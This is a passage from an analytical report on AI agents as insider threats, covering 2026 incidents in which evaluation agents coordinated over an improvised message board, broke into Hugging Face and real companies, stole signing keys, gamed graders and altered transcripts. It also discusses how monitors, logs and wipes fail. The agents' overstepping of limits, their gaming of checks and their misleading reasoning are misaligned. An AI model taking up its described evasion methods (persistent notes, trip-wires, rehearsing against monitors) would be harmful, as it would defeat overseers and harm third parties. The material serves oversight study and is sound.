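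A third case shows that agents could use the board to restrain one another as well as to recruit one another. An agent found that it could use an email account through a computer the group had broken into. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering (tricking a person into helping an attacker), so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. An agent named 38148C, apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the malicious dataset, vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it.

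These cases rule out the extreme version of the calculation, in which every copy does the same thing. Copies can reach different decisions because each has its own task and working text, and because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Wijk and colleagues looked for ethical objections in only a sample of transcripts, so there may have been other refusals. Up to about fifty of the 533 agents they counted did not join the attack, for reasons that could range from ethical objections to running out of budget.

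Someone who refuses to join a human conspiracy endangers it because he knows about the plan and could report it. The agent that refused in July also knew about the plan, but it told no human, and the attack continued without it. For a defender, the share of copies that would report an attack matters far more than the share that would decline to join it.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Having many copies did not make the agents efficient. The successor wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". The rules for shared work also failed often. One agent announced a risky plan that it would carry out unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that its files had changed despite a hold it had placed on them. It suspected somebody "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase, and rushed to undo the change before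 its next job ran.

Impersonation also became a problem. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. Several agents then adopted digital signatures, which let readers check that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. The scheme could not show whether the first claim to a name was honest, and at least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

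The agents also passed on bad theories. Their computing environments occasionally reset without warning, and agents looked for the cause, partly because a reset might load one of their easier target programs. After one wave of resets, an agent announced that they were periodic and told others to prepare for the next wave at a particular time, but it did not come. Two days later, another agent predicted a wave from the interval between two earlier ones and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but that prediction was also wrong.

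The agents' belief in an imagined examiner wasted more effort than any other mistake. Agents read the same paper, drew the same conclusion and built most of their projects on it. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others that a calculated flag had worked. A more varied group might have included more members who doubted the theory. The agents' similarity made them easy to recruit, but it probably also made them slow to notice that they were wrong.

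### The sudden exit on 12 July

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including JAN183411 and most of the other leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. GPT-5.6 Sol classified eleven agents as the most important in the Hugging Face attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because the agents had started at different times and they found no discussion of budgets about to run out together.

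A human group would be unlikely to lose all its leaders within a minute because of a fault or routine operation on someone else's computers. The agents had no control over the loss and apparently no warning of it. They had organised themselves, but they still depended on OpenAI's machines for everything they did.

The exit weakened the attack but did not end it. Activity on the board dropped, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents downloading a large private file on the evening of 12 July and copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July. An agent that called itself CDA23 became an important coordinator that day. A leader was easy to replace because the other agents had similar abilities and could read the same board. The attack stopped after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents tested their credentials, found that they no longer worked and reported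 this on the board. Others decided to wait until service returned.

An operator has powers over copies of a model that no employer has over a group of employees. After OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It could do this to every copy without identifying which ones had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could not use this power during the attack because it did not know what its agents were doing.

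The power to shut agents down also depends on keeping them away from the systems that run them. On 13 July, agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in further evaluation runs gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI still managed to shut everything down, but the agents had been trying to complete a test, not to keep themselves running.

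### How far the incident applies to ordinary deployment

The July agents differed from a misaligned model in an ordinary workplace. They were pursuing a high score, and their assigned task in the test was to attack software. They knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Most of their concealment targeted automated checks.

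That makes the message board poor evidence about secret cooperation. The board had 1.2 million entries by 19 July, so copies that wanted to avoid attention could hardly have used it. Traffic from an earlier group of agents had already overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and prompted a security investigation. Agents that had to stay hidden would need a much quieter way to find one another, and the incident does not show whether they could recruit hundreds of copies that way.

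OpenAI had also removed several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had switched off the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests or actions) that normally block cyberattacks, and it ran the agents without the standing instructions it uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents in ExploitGym attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software reduced the rate to less than 1% of the original level. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own products and designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

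The research model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so its behaviour is limited evidence about products. The incident is still relevant to deployment because developers use unreleased models inside their own companies. Also, 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though those copies ran with fewer safeguards than usual.

The high participation rate covers only the agents that reached the message board, about 1,200 of the at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. Nobody knows how many of the other agents would have joined if they had come across the board.

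OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own account makes the combination look somewhat less rare, since agents had been improvising message boards in training for two months. Wijk and colleagues note that such boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, but their agreement with OpenAI did not allow them to examine whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. Ordinary workplaces also have impossible tasks, and increasingly have many agents that share a package store, a code repository or a folder of notes. Operators can't easily make every task solvable, but they can find out which of these shared systems their agents can write to.

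## Memory between runs: what OpenAI's agents lost and kept

Shared systems also matter because a note an agent writes there can remain after its run ends. Without such notes, an agent normally begins each run knowing nothing about earlier runs.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during deployment, so whatever a copy learns exists only in its working text. When the run ends, the operator may keep that text as a transcript, but the next copy gets only the same weights, a new task, and whatever files the operator lets it read. If yesterday's copy found a server without a password, today's copy would have to find it again.

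A human attacker would find this lack of memory crippling. The SolarWinds intruders spent months studying the company before they tested anything. An agent without memory would have to do its reconnaissance, write its backdoor and insert it in a single run. It would repeat old mistakes because it would have no record of which attempts had failed or set off an alarm. It also couldn't tell how often other copies had already taken the same risk. Postponing the attack by a month wouldn't help, because the copy running then would have no record of the plan.

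Notes can greatly reduce the number of runs an attack takes. Suppose an attack requires five discoveries in sequence, and an agent has a 10% chance of making each one before it gets stuck. An agent that starts from nothing has a one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) chance of making all five in one run. If each agent leaves notes and the next continues from where the last got stuck, the attack takes 46 runs on average. Running many agents can partly make up for the lack of shared memory. If an operator launches 50,000 agents that share nothing, the chance that at least one completes the attack is about 39%, assuming their attempts are independent.

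### The message boards of May and June

The boards began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the files. It failed, but the attempt wrote a file to the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the database, so it left a file in the store asking for a copy. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

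Over the next six weeks, agents built on one another's discoveries. By 26 May they had reached the internet by tricking the store into making requests for them, and OpenAI found that they had relied partly on information from the board. A month later they were using the board to share the exact form of these requests. On 26 June an agent obtained administrator rights over the store, and another used those rights to create a permanent user account. Agents then installed scripts that let them run commands on the store until 4 July. Such accounts and scripts outlast the run that created them, so later agents could use access they had not obtained themselves.

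After the store broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, and on 6 July it switched to a newly built one. It removed the login agents had shared, blocked the route to administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the switch erased every message on the board.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the earliest runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC. Around three hours later, an agent reached a public website. By 17:00 on 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again, now through the new store.

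The agents that built the July boards were new copies, in runs that started after the wipe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, writes that the agents "proved to be persistent" and set up a new version of the board, which makes it sound as if the same agents had returned.

### Why the boards came back

Three explanations are plausible, and each calls for a different repair. If the new agents had found old notes, OpenAI would need to wipe its systems more thoroughly. If training had given the model a habit of leaving notes, OpenAI would need to retrain or replace it. If any capable model would have the same idea when it was stuck and had access to a shared store, OpenAI would need to change the store.

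Old notes are the least likely explanation. The boards in May consisted of text files, while PHASEONE10841 put its messages in folder names. It also behaved as if it were working out the idea for itself. About seven hours before it posted its first message, it discovered that it could create folders, and at first it was looking for code or leaked information. Messages on its board began with "zz", which put them at the top of the list that agents normally saw. Wijk and colleagues think PHASEONE10841 may have got the prefix from a repository called "zzhacked". That might suggest an older influence, but if the store was as clean as OpenAI says, the repository's name must have appeared there after the wipe.

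Training is a more likely source, because it had reinforced the habit of using shared systems to exchange notes. OpenAI found that agents often wrote the first of these notes as a kind of external memory, or just to test the system. Reinforcement changes the weights, and later copies run on the changed weights. The weights don't change during deployment, so one run cannot influence the next in this way.

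The timing fits this explanation. In the spring, 22 days passed between the first file agents are known to have written to the store and the first note asking for help. In July, agents were exchanging messages within about twenty hours. The comparison is rough, because so many agents faced impossible tasks in July that some would probably have found a way to communicate quickly even without the habit.

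The situation clearly matters too. The agent that left the note on 12 May had no known message board to imitate. It needed something, guessed that another agent might have it, and wrote in one of the few places it could. PHASEONE10841 reasoned in much the same way two months later. But the agent in May may already have had relevant habits, since OpenAI trains its models to work together.

Training and the situation probably both contributed, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each did. OpenAI could find out by giving the same tasks and a clean store to a version of the model saved before May. If that version set up boards just as often, the later training would have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's participation doesn't settle the question, because joining a board is easier than inventing one.

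The wipe removed what earlier agents had learned about the old store, including their working commands and administrator accounts. Much of that knowledge would have been useless anyway, because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it depended on. The new agents found other ways through within hours. An attacker's memory loss protects a defender less when the attacker can rediscover what it needs that quickly.

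### What one agent told its successor

Once the July board existed, agents could pass on detailed accounts of what they had learned. PHASEONE10841 posted its notes for a successor with a larger budget, as an encoded file split across several messages. The successor learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected the source code of one program, and decided not to check it again. It also learned that other agents were investigating an outside computer, which agents later used for easier access to the internet. A new run normally could not know either of these things.

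PHASEONE10841 also passed on a mistake when it warned its successor about the examiner the agents had imagined. Notes can save an agent from repeating work, but they also make it easier to accept a conclusion without checking it.

The two agents ran at the same time for part of 9 July, so this was closer to a conversation between colleagues than to one person remembering an earlier attempt. PHASEONE10841 even tried a technique from a project its successor had started. But the file didn't depend on its author still being there, so an agent that started the next day could also have read it if it found the board.

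After 13 July, Wijk and colleagues saw a new group of agents rediscover the board and adopt the digital signatures that earlier agents had introduced. The new agents needed no instruction because they could copy the signed messages already there.

### Resets and runs that ended

When an agent's container (its separate computing environment) accidentally reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages it had written but could not remember sending.

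Agents began copying their notes to the board so they could recover them after a reset. The overall loss was probably small. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of what agents did after they found the board. A reset could still seriously set back an agent, but the other agents kept whatever it had already shared.

Some agents wanted to lose part of their memory. They believed that the imagined examiner would disqualify them if their transcript showed that they had seen a calculated flag, and they called such an agent "poisoned". One considered causing a reset to get a clean transcript. The investigators found no sign that any agent had managed this by 13 July. An agent that did would also have had to avoid reading the flag on the board again. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks.

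The board also let agents learn from attempts that ended a run. On 9 July, an agent called 53927 volunteered to test a way of causing a reset and said it would report the result, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. If 53927 had been working alone, the next agent with the same idea would have had no warning.

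Agents found a way to collect information after their runs had finished. They were trying to learn how the grading program worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving a "trip-wire", a script that would send a message to the board when a program read the file containing the flag. Several early trip-wires went off by mistake because agents touched their own flag files. On 11 July, one revealed the beginning of the command that started the grading program, which later agents used to aim their trip-wires more precisely.

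A trip-wire did not benefit the agent that set it, and a faulty one could make that agent fail its task. Only agents that were still running or started later could use the result. This kind of memory therefore depended on agents being willing to help one another, as well as on having somewhere to write. A model whose copies cared only about their own scores might leave fewer useful notes, even with the same shared store.

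### Stolen keys in the package store

The clearest case of one run benefiting from another came after the attack on Hugging Face. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes. Anyone with that key can make passes that the system accepts as genuine. Agents left the encrypted key in the store, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making passes.

Six days later, agents in a separate test found this material in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. They decrypted the key, made a new pass and regained administrator access. These agents were copies of a different internal model, with different weights from the agents that had led the attack. OpenAI points out that they didn't need a hidden program that stayed in the system, because they could make new passes whenever they wanted.

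In this case, a thorough wipe would have helped. So would replacing the signing key, which would have made the stolen copy useless wherever agents had hidden it. Ending the runs that stole the key did neither. An operator needs to replace exposed credentials after a bad run, much as a company normally cancels a dismissed employee's passwords, even though the agent responsible no longer exists.

### A run long enough to need no notes

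An agent needs notes less if it has enough time to finish its task in one run. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks. The company had given some staff limited access to the model, and paused that access when the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes two incidents. In one, researchers asked the model to work on a public challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent more than an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as the challenge's instructions required. In the other incident, the model learned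 that other models had solved the problem it was working on, and tried to access their private submissions.

NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes a statement by OpenAI that earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they met such a restriction, while the new model "often kept trying". The new model didn't need to remember an earlier run, because its working text was still available as it tried one route, saw it fail and looked for another. Memory that lasts for one run may be enough for an attack that takes an hour, but it would not have been enough for the SolarWinds intruders, who had to wait for the company to release an update and for customers to install it.

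Among other changes, OpenAI retrained the model to keep better track of its instructions during long tasks. This suggests that the instruction to use only Slack may have lost some of its influence as the run went on. The model may also have still had the instruction in view but given priority to the rules of the challenge. An attacker's poor memory helps the defender, but if the model did lose track of the instruction, forgetting made the agent less safe, because an agent also needs to remember what its operator has forbidden.

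OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and can stop a session, and then restored limited access. If an agent tests a network connection, reads a settings file and later uploads some text, a monitor that checks each action without regard to earlier ones may flag none of these steps. The new monitor can connect them because it examines the whole run. It would still have trouble with an attack that agents spread across several runs by leaving notes, unless it could also compare runs.

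### Memory as a product feature

Developers can also give agents a memory deliberately. The simplest method is a notes file that the agent can edit and the product loads at the start of each run. A product can also save summaries of earlier conversations or let the agent search the conversations themselves. Several widely used chat assistants and coding agents offer such features, which can save agents from repeating work. For example, the coding agent that fixed the slow monthly reports could record how the team runs its tests, so the next copy wouldn't have to work it out.

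A misaligned agent could use the same file to record the location of a password or the name of a check that nobody reads. The risk depends a good deal on who can read and change the notes. If the product keeps a separate file for each project, a discovery in one project won't automatically reach agents working on another, but a single company-wide file would spread it much further. People can also review a short plain-text file fairly easily, whereas the July board was far too long for that.

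Switching off the memory feature does not guarantee that an agent will forget. OpenAI set up its store to supply software packages, but agents also used it to keep notes. Code comments, file names, support tickets and draft emails could serve the same purpose if later agents can read them.

### When a threat model can assume forgetting

A threat model can reasonably assume that a new copy of the model doesn't know the details of earlier runs if nobody has trained the model on those runs and the copy can't read anything earlier agents were able to write. An operator can control what its agents read and write, though this is hard in a busy workplace where sharing files is part of the job. Customers usually have to trust the developer about what goes into training.

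Information can also pass between models through training, because developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an earlier one. OpenAI now plans to filter such text more carefully for material that could encourage misaligned behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model might eventually have influenced OpenAI's products in this way. Public accounts of the July incident could also pass information to future models, which may be trained on their explanations of how agents used folder names as messages.

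Ending a run or wiping stored data does not change a model's tendencies. Unless the developer changes the weights, the next copy will have the same tendencies as the last, and it may arrive at the same approach if it meets the same problem.

Operators can test part of the assumption by having an agent in one run write a harmless code word in every place it can reach, then asking agents in later runs to look for it. If a later agent finds the code word, it could also find a stolen password.

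## Constant logging: breaches found in the records months later

A new copy of a model normally knows nothing about earlier runs, but its operator can keep a full record of them. A human intruder remembers what he did, and the defenders have to work it out from what he left on their machines.

Those traces can be sparse. The software that the SolarWinds intruders abandoned let CrowdStrike infer a little about how they had debugged it, but SolarWinds never established how they got in. The defenders had no record of the intruders' discussions, failed experiments or reasons for choosing one victim over another.

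In 2026, models belonging to two leading AI companies broke into other organisations' computers, and neither company realised it at the time. Such attacks would seem very likely to be noticed, because an agent's transcript covers the preparation and the failures as well as the attack itself, and the operator holds it, not the victim.

A log stops an attack only if the operator records the event, keeps the record, has a person or program read it, and acts on what it shows. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. The FBI, for example, had records of Hanssen's searches but did not read them.

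### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that the company, which develops the Claude models, found in its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified break-ins at three real organisations. The search covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained the break-ins.

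All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They took place in, or in contact with, test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

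In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and broke into that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, an internal research model could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

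Claude Mythos 5 carried out the remaining break-in. The fictional company's files included instructions for new staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude published a malicious package under that name. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained some of that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

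### Why nobody had noticed

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that it went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the late discovery. Neither it nor Irregular knew the internet was open. Monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring it uses for released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards.

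The setting probably also made the break-ins harder to recognise. Password theft would stand out if an agent were fixing a slow monthly report, but it is the assignment in a capture-the-flag exercise, so a transcript of an attack on a real company can look much like a successful test. A careful reader would still have found clues in Opus 4.7's transcripts, because in all four of its runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and then carried on.

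Anthropic initially reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Their logs may have contained traces, but the attacker's transcripts led to the discovery. In the SolarWinds and Hugging Face cases, by contrast, the victims found the attacks themselves.

PyPI's automated security systems responded the fastest, removing the malicious package without help from Anthropic. Until the July review, no one had examined the transcript in which Claude created the package.

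### A fourth break-in and a wider search

In September, Anthropic disclosed an older break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company already had the transcript, but its July search missed it. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search so many records quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company identified that set in August while gathering records for METR to examine.

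The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and the company had missed it in a search specifically for such cases. Readers of the July report had no way to tell that the list was incomplete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

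This is fairly good evidence that no large group of similar break-ins remains in those records. It is weaker evidence that no individual case was missed, because the search was tested against only four known incidents and Claude never reviewed anything that the first scan passed over. Internet access is also not always a useful warning sign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Signs of internet access would not have distinguished that run from one in which the model behaved properly.

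People read very little of what such searches cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another review of old records, this time for misuse by people. Software flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They read fewer than one transcript for every million chats. Reading so few may be a sensible use of staff time, but the result depends almost entirely on how well the software chose what to flag. Anthropic concluded that the gap in its filters made it more likely that other problems of this kind existed unnoticed.

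### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI staff did read some of the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that shows which services other computers are running. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

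Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before and used them until the store broke down a week later. Responders investigating the breakdown found signs that someone had taken control of the store. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had identified it on 27 June.

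OpenAI had recorded the activity, kept the records and read enough of them to understand much of what was happening, but it didn't respond soon enough. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

The on-call staff's decision is easier to understand given that network scans are unremarkable in a test that asks thousands of agents to attack software, and that security staff deal with many false alarms. OpenAI also observes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff looking for an outside intruder may see agents leaving one another notes as a curiosity. Researchers who study the models' behaviour might have seen them as a serious warning, but they wouldn't normally investigate a port sweep.

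The delay continued after the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's records contained the attackers' transcripts, but nobody there had connected them to the breach. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity involving the package store's access rights. The investigation found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own response.

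### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Once an operator knows that an attack has happened, it can justify a much more thorough search, but the amount of text is still a serious obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. A token is a fragment of text that a model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

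The investigators had only six days, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, or roughly $300 per transcript. At the same rate, examining the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search would cost about $43 million, and all 481 million transcripts in its later search nearly $150 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because most transcripts are much shorter than those from the July attack and the $400,000 also paid for work on the message board. Still, costs on this scale are why operators use cheap scans to choose which transcripts to examine closely.

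Wijk and colleagues call their AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some of the mistakes made the agents in the transcripts look better than they were. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that reported this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no specific case of an analyst lying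 to them, but they could not rule this out, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

The investigators also found it hard to know whether they had the right transcripts. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285, most of which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a fuller set, chosen with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators took 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and found the likely author of six more.

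The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. A single record can look complete when most of it is missing, and it can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were all small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. In its report, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

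Human intruders tamper with evidence too, as the SolarWinds intruders did when they removed their tools. An AI operator has an advantage over most victims of human intruders, because it can decide in advance to store the record where the agent cannot reach it. The July agents had administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but could not be sure because of the timing.

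### When the written reasoning misleads

The chain of thought in a model's records has no human equivalent. A model often writes down its reasons as it works, whereas investigators had to ask Hanssen about his motives afterwards. Researchers call how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought "monitorability".

The agents' reasoning was easy to monitor in the July attack. OpenAI found that they wrote very openly about trying to deceive the grading program. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to disguise their own reasoning but found no evidence of any. They suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned to write them without regard for how they might be graded. If so, the openness depends on how OpenAI trains its models and could disappear if the training changed.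 Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning might reduce misbehaviour, or it might lead to the same misbehaviour with more innocent explanations.

In another case, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The company is cautiously optimistic that this was most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave "still tend to appear in its reasoning". This argument is somewhat circular, because researchers know most about the attempts they detected, and they are less likely to detect an attempt that the model never mentioned.

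The Mythos 5 break-in is a clearer warning against taking a model's recorded reasoning at face value. Early in that run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then wrote that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. In July, Anthropic reported, based on this reasoning, that Claude had believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from its own statements.

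Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments that no one can do with a human intruder. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the preceding text, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

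It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 had a better-informed view that it did not write down. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. For someone monitoring the model, the more important finding is that its stated belief poorly predicted its actions.

Restarting a run can also show that a log makes a model look better behaved than it is. In the transcript, the internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. These experiments require access to the model as well as the log, so Wijk and colleagues could not run them on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

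Misleading reasoning can fool a monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught three of the four incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic considers that incident the most worrying.

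Software that can block actions during a run did better. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and that the filters it uses to stop cyberattacks by one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. Anthropic ran these tests on its own safeguards, using cases it already knew about. A monitor is harder to mislead if it can check the model's claims against evidence the model did not write. A network log showing a connection to the public internet would have immediately contradicted Mythos 5's account. Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence from outside the transcripts for a similar reason.

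### Reading in time

Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone reading the logs several hours late could still have stopped some of them before the worst of the damage. The attack on Hugging Face also took more than a day to develop.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. Before July, it had mostly monitored the reasoning of models that its employees used for coding, and paid less attention to research tests like ExploitGym. It claims its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for, and an alert on 27 June had not stopped a test.

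Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This may matter more than the faster alerts, because the on-call staff would now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Even this would be too slow for some attacks. Mythos 5's package was public for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. Preventing that kind of harm requires a monitor that can block actions before the agent takes them, but such a monitor also interrupts legitimate work when it blocks an action by mistake.

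Logs are worth keeping even if nobody reads them in time to stop an attack. Anthropic used its logs to warn organisations that did not know anyone had broken in, and OpenAI used its logs to identify which credentials it needed to report. Threat modellers can reasonably assume that a well-logged model will leave enough evidence for someone to reconstruct an attack. They should count on the logs to prevent one only if the operator can name who or what reads them, how soon, and who has the authority to stop the run.

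## Rehearsal: what the model and its testers can each try out

A good log records an agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones, so an agent that tries something forbidden to see what happens leaves evidence against itself. Human attackers can often avoid this by rehearsing elsewhere. Someone planning to break into a company can install the same security software on a spare computer and attack that computer until something works. The intruders who breached SolarWinds did rehearse on the company's own systems, but they used test code that would not have revealed the backdoor.

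An agent at work normally has nowhere to practice unobserved, so it can test whether a monitor would notice it copying a password file only by copying one. Its developer can build a simulated workplace, watch how a copy of the model behaves there, and repeat the test a thousand times with one email changed, each time using a copy that has no memory of the other runs.

A private copy of the target helps an attacker because testing a trick takes many tries. To be 95% sure that a monitor detects the trick less than one time in ten, the attacker needs 29 undetected tries in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Those tries take only time on a private copy, but on the live system they would probably end the attack. Even a monitor that detects only one try in twenty has a 77% chance of detecting at least one of the 29.

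The attacker on the live system also can't be sure which attempts went unnoticed. In June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents were misusing the package store and let the test continue. This would have looked the same to the agents as if nobody had noticed.

### Knowing a defence and practising against it

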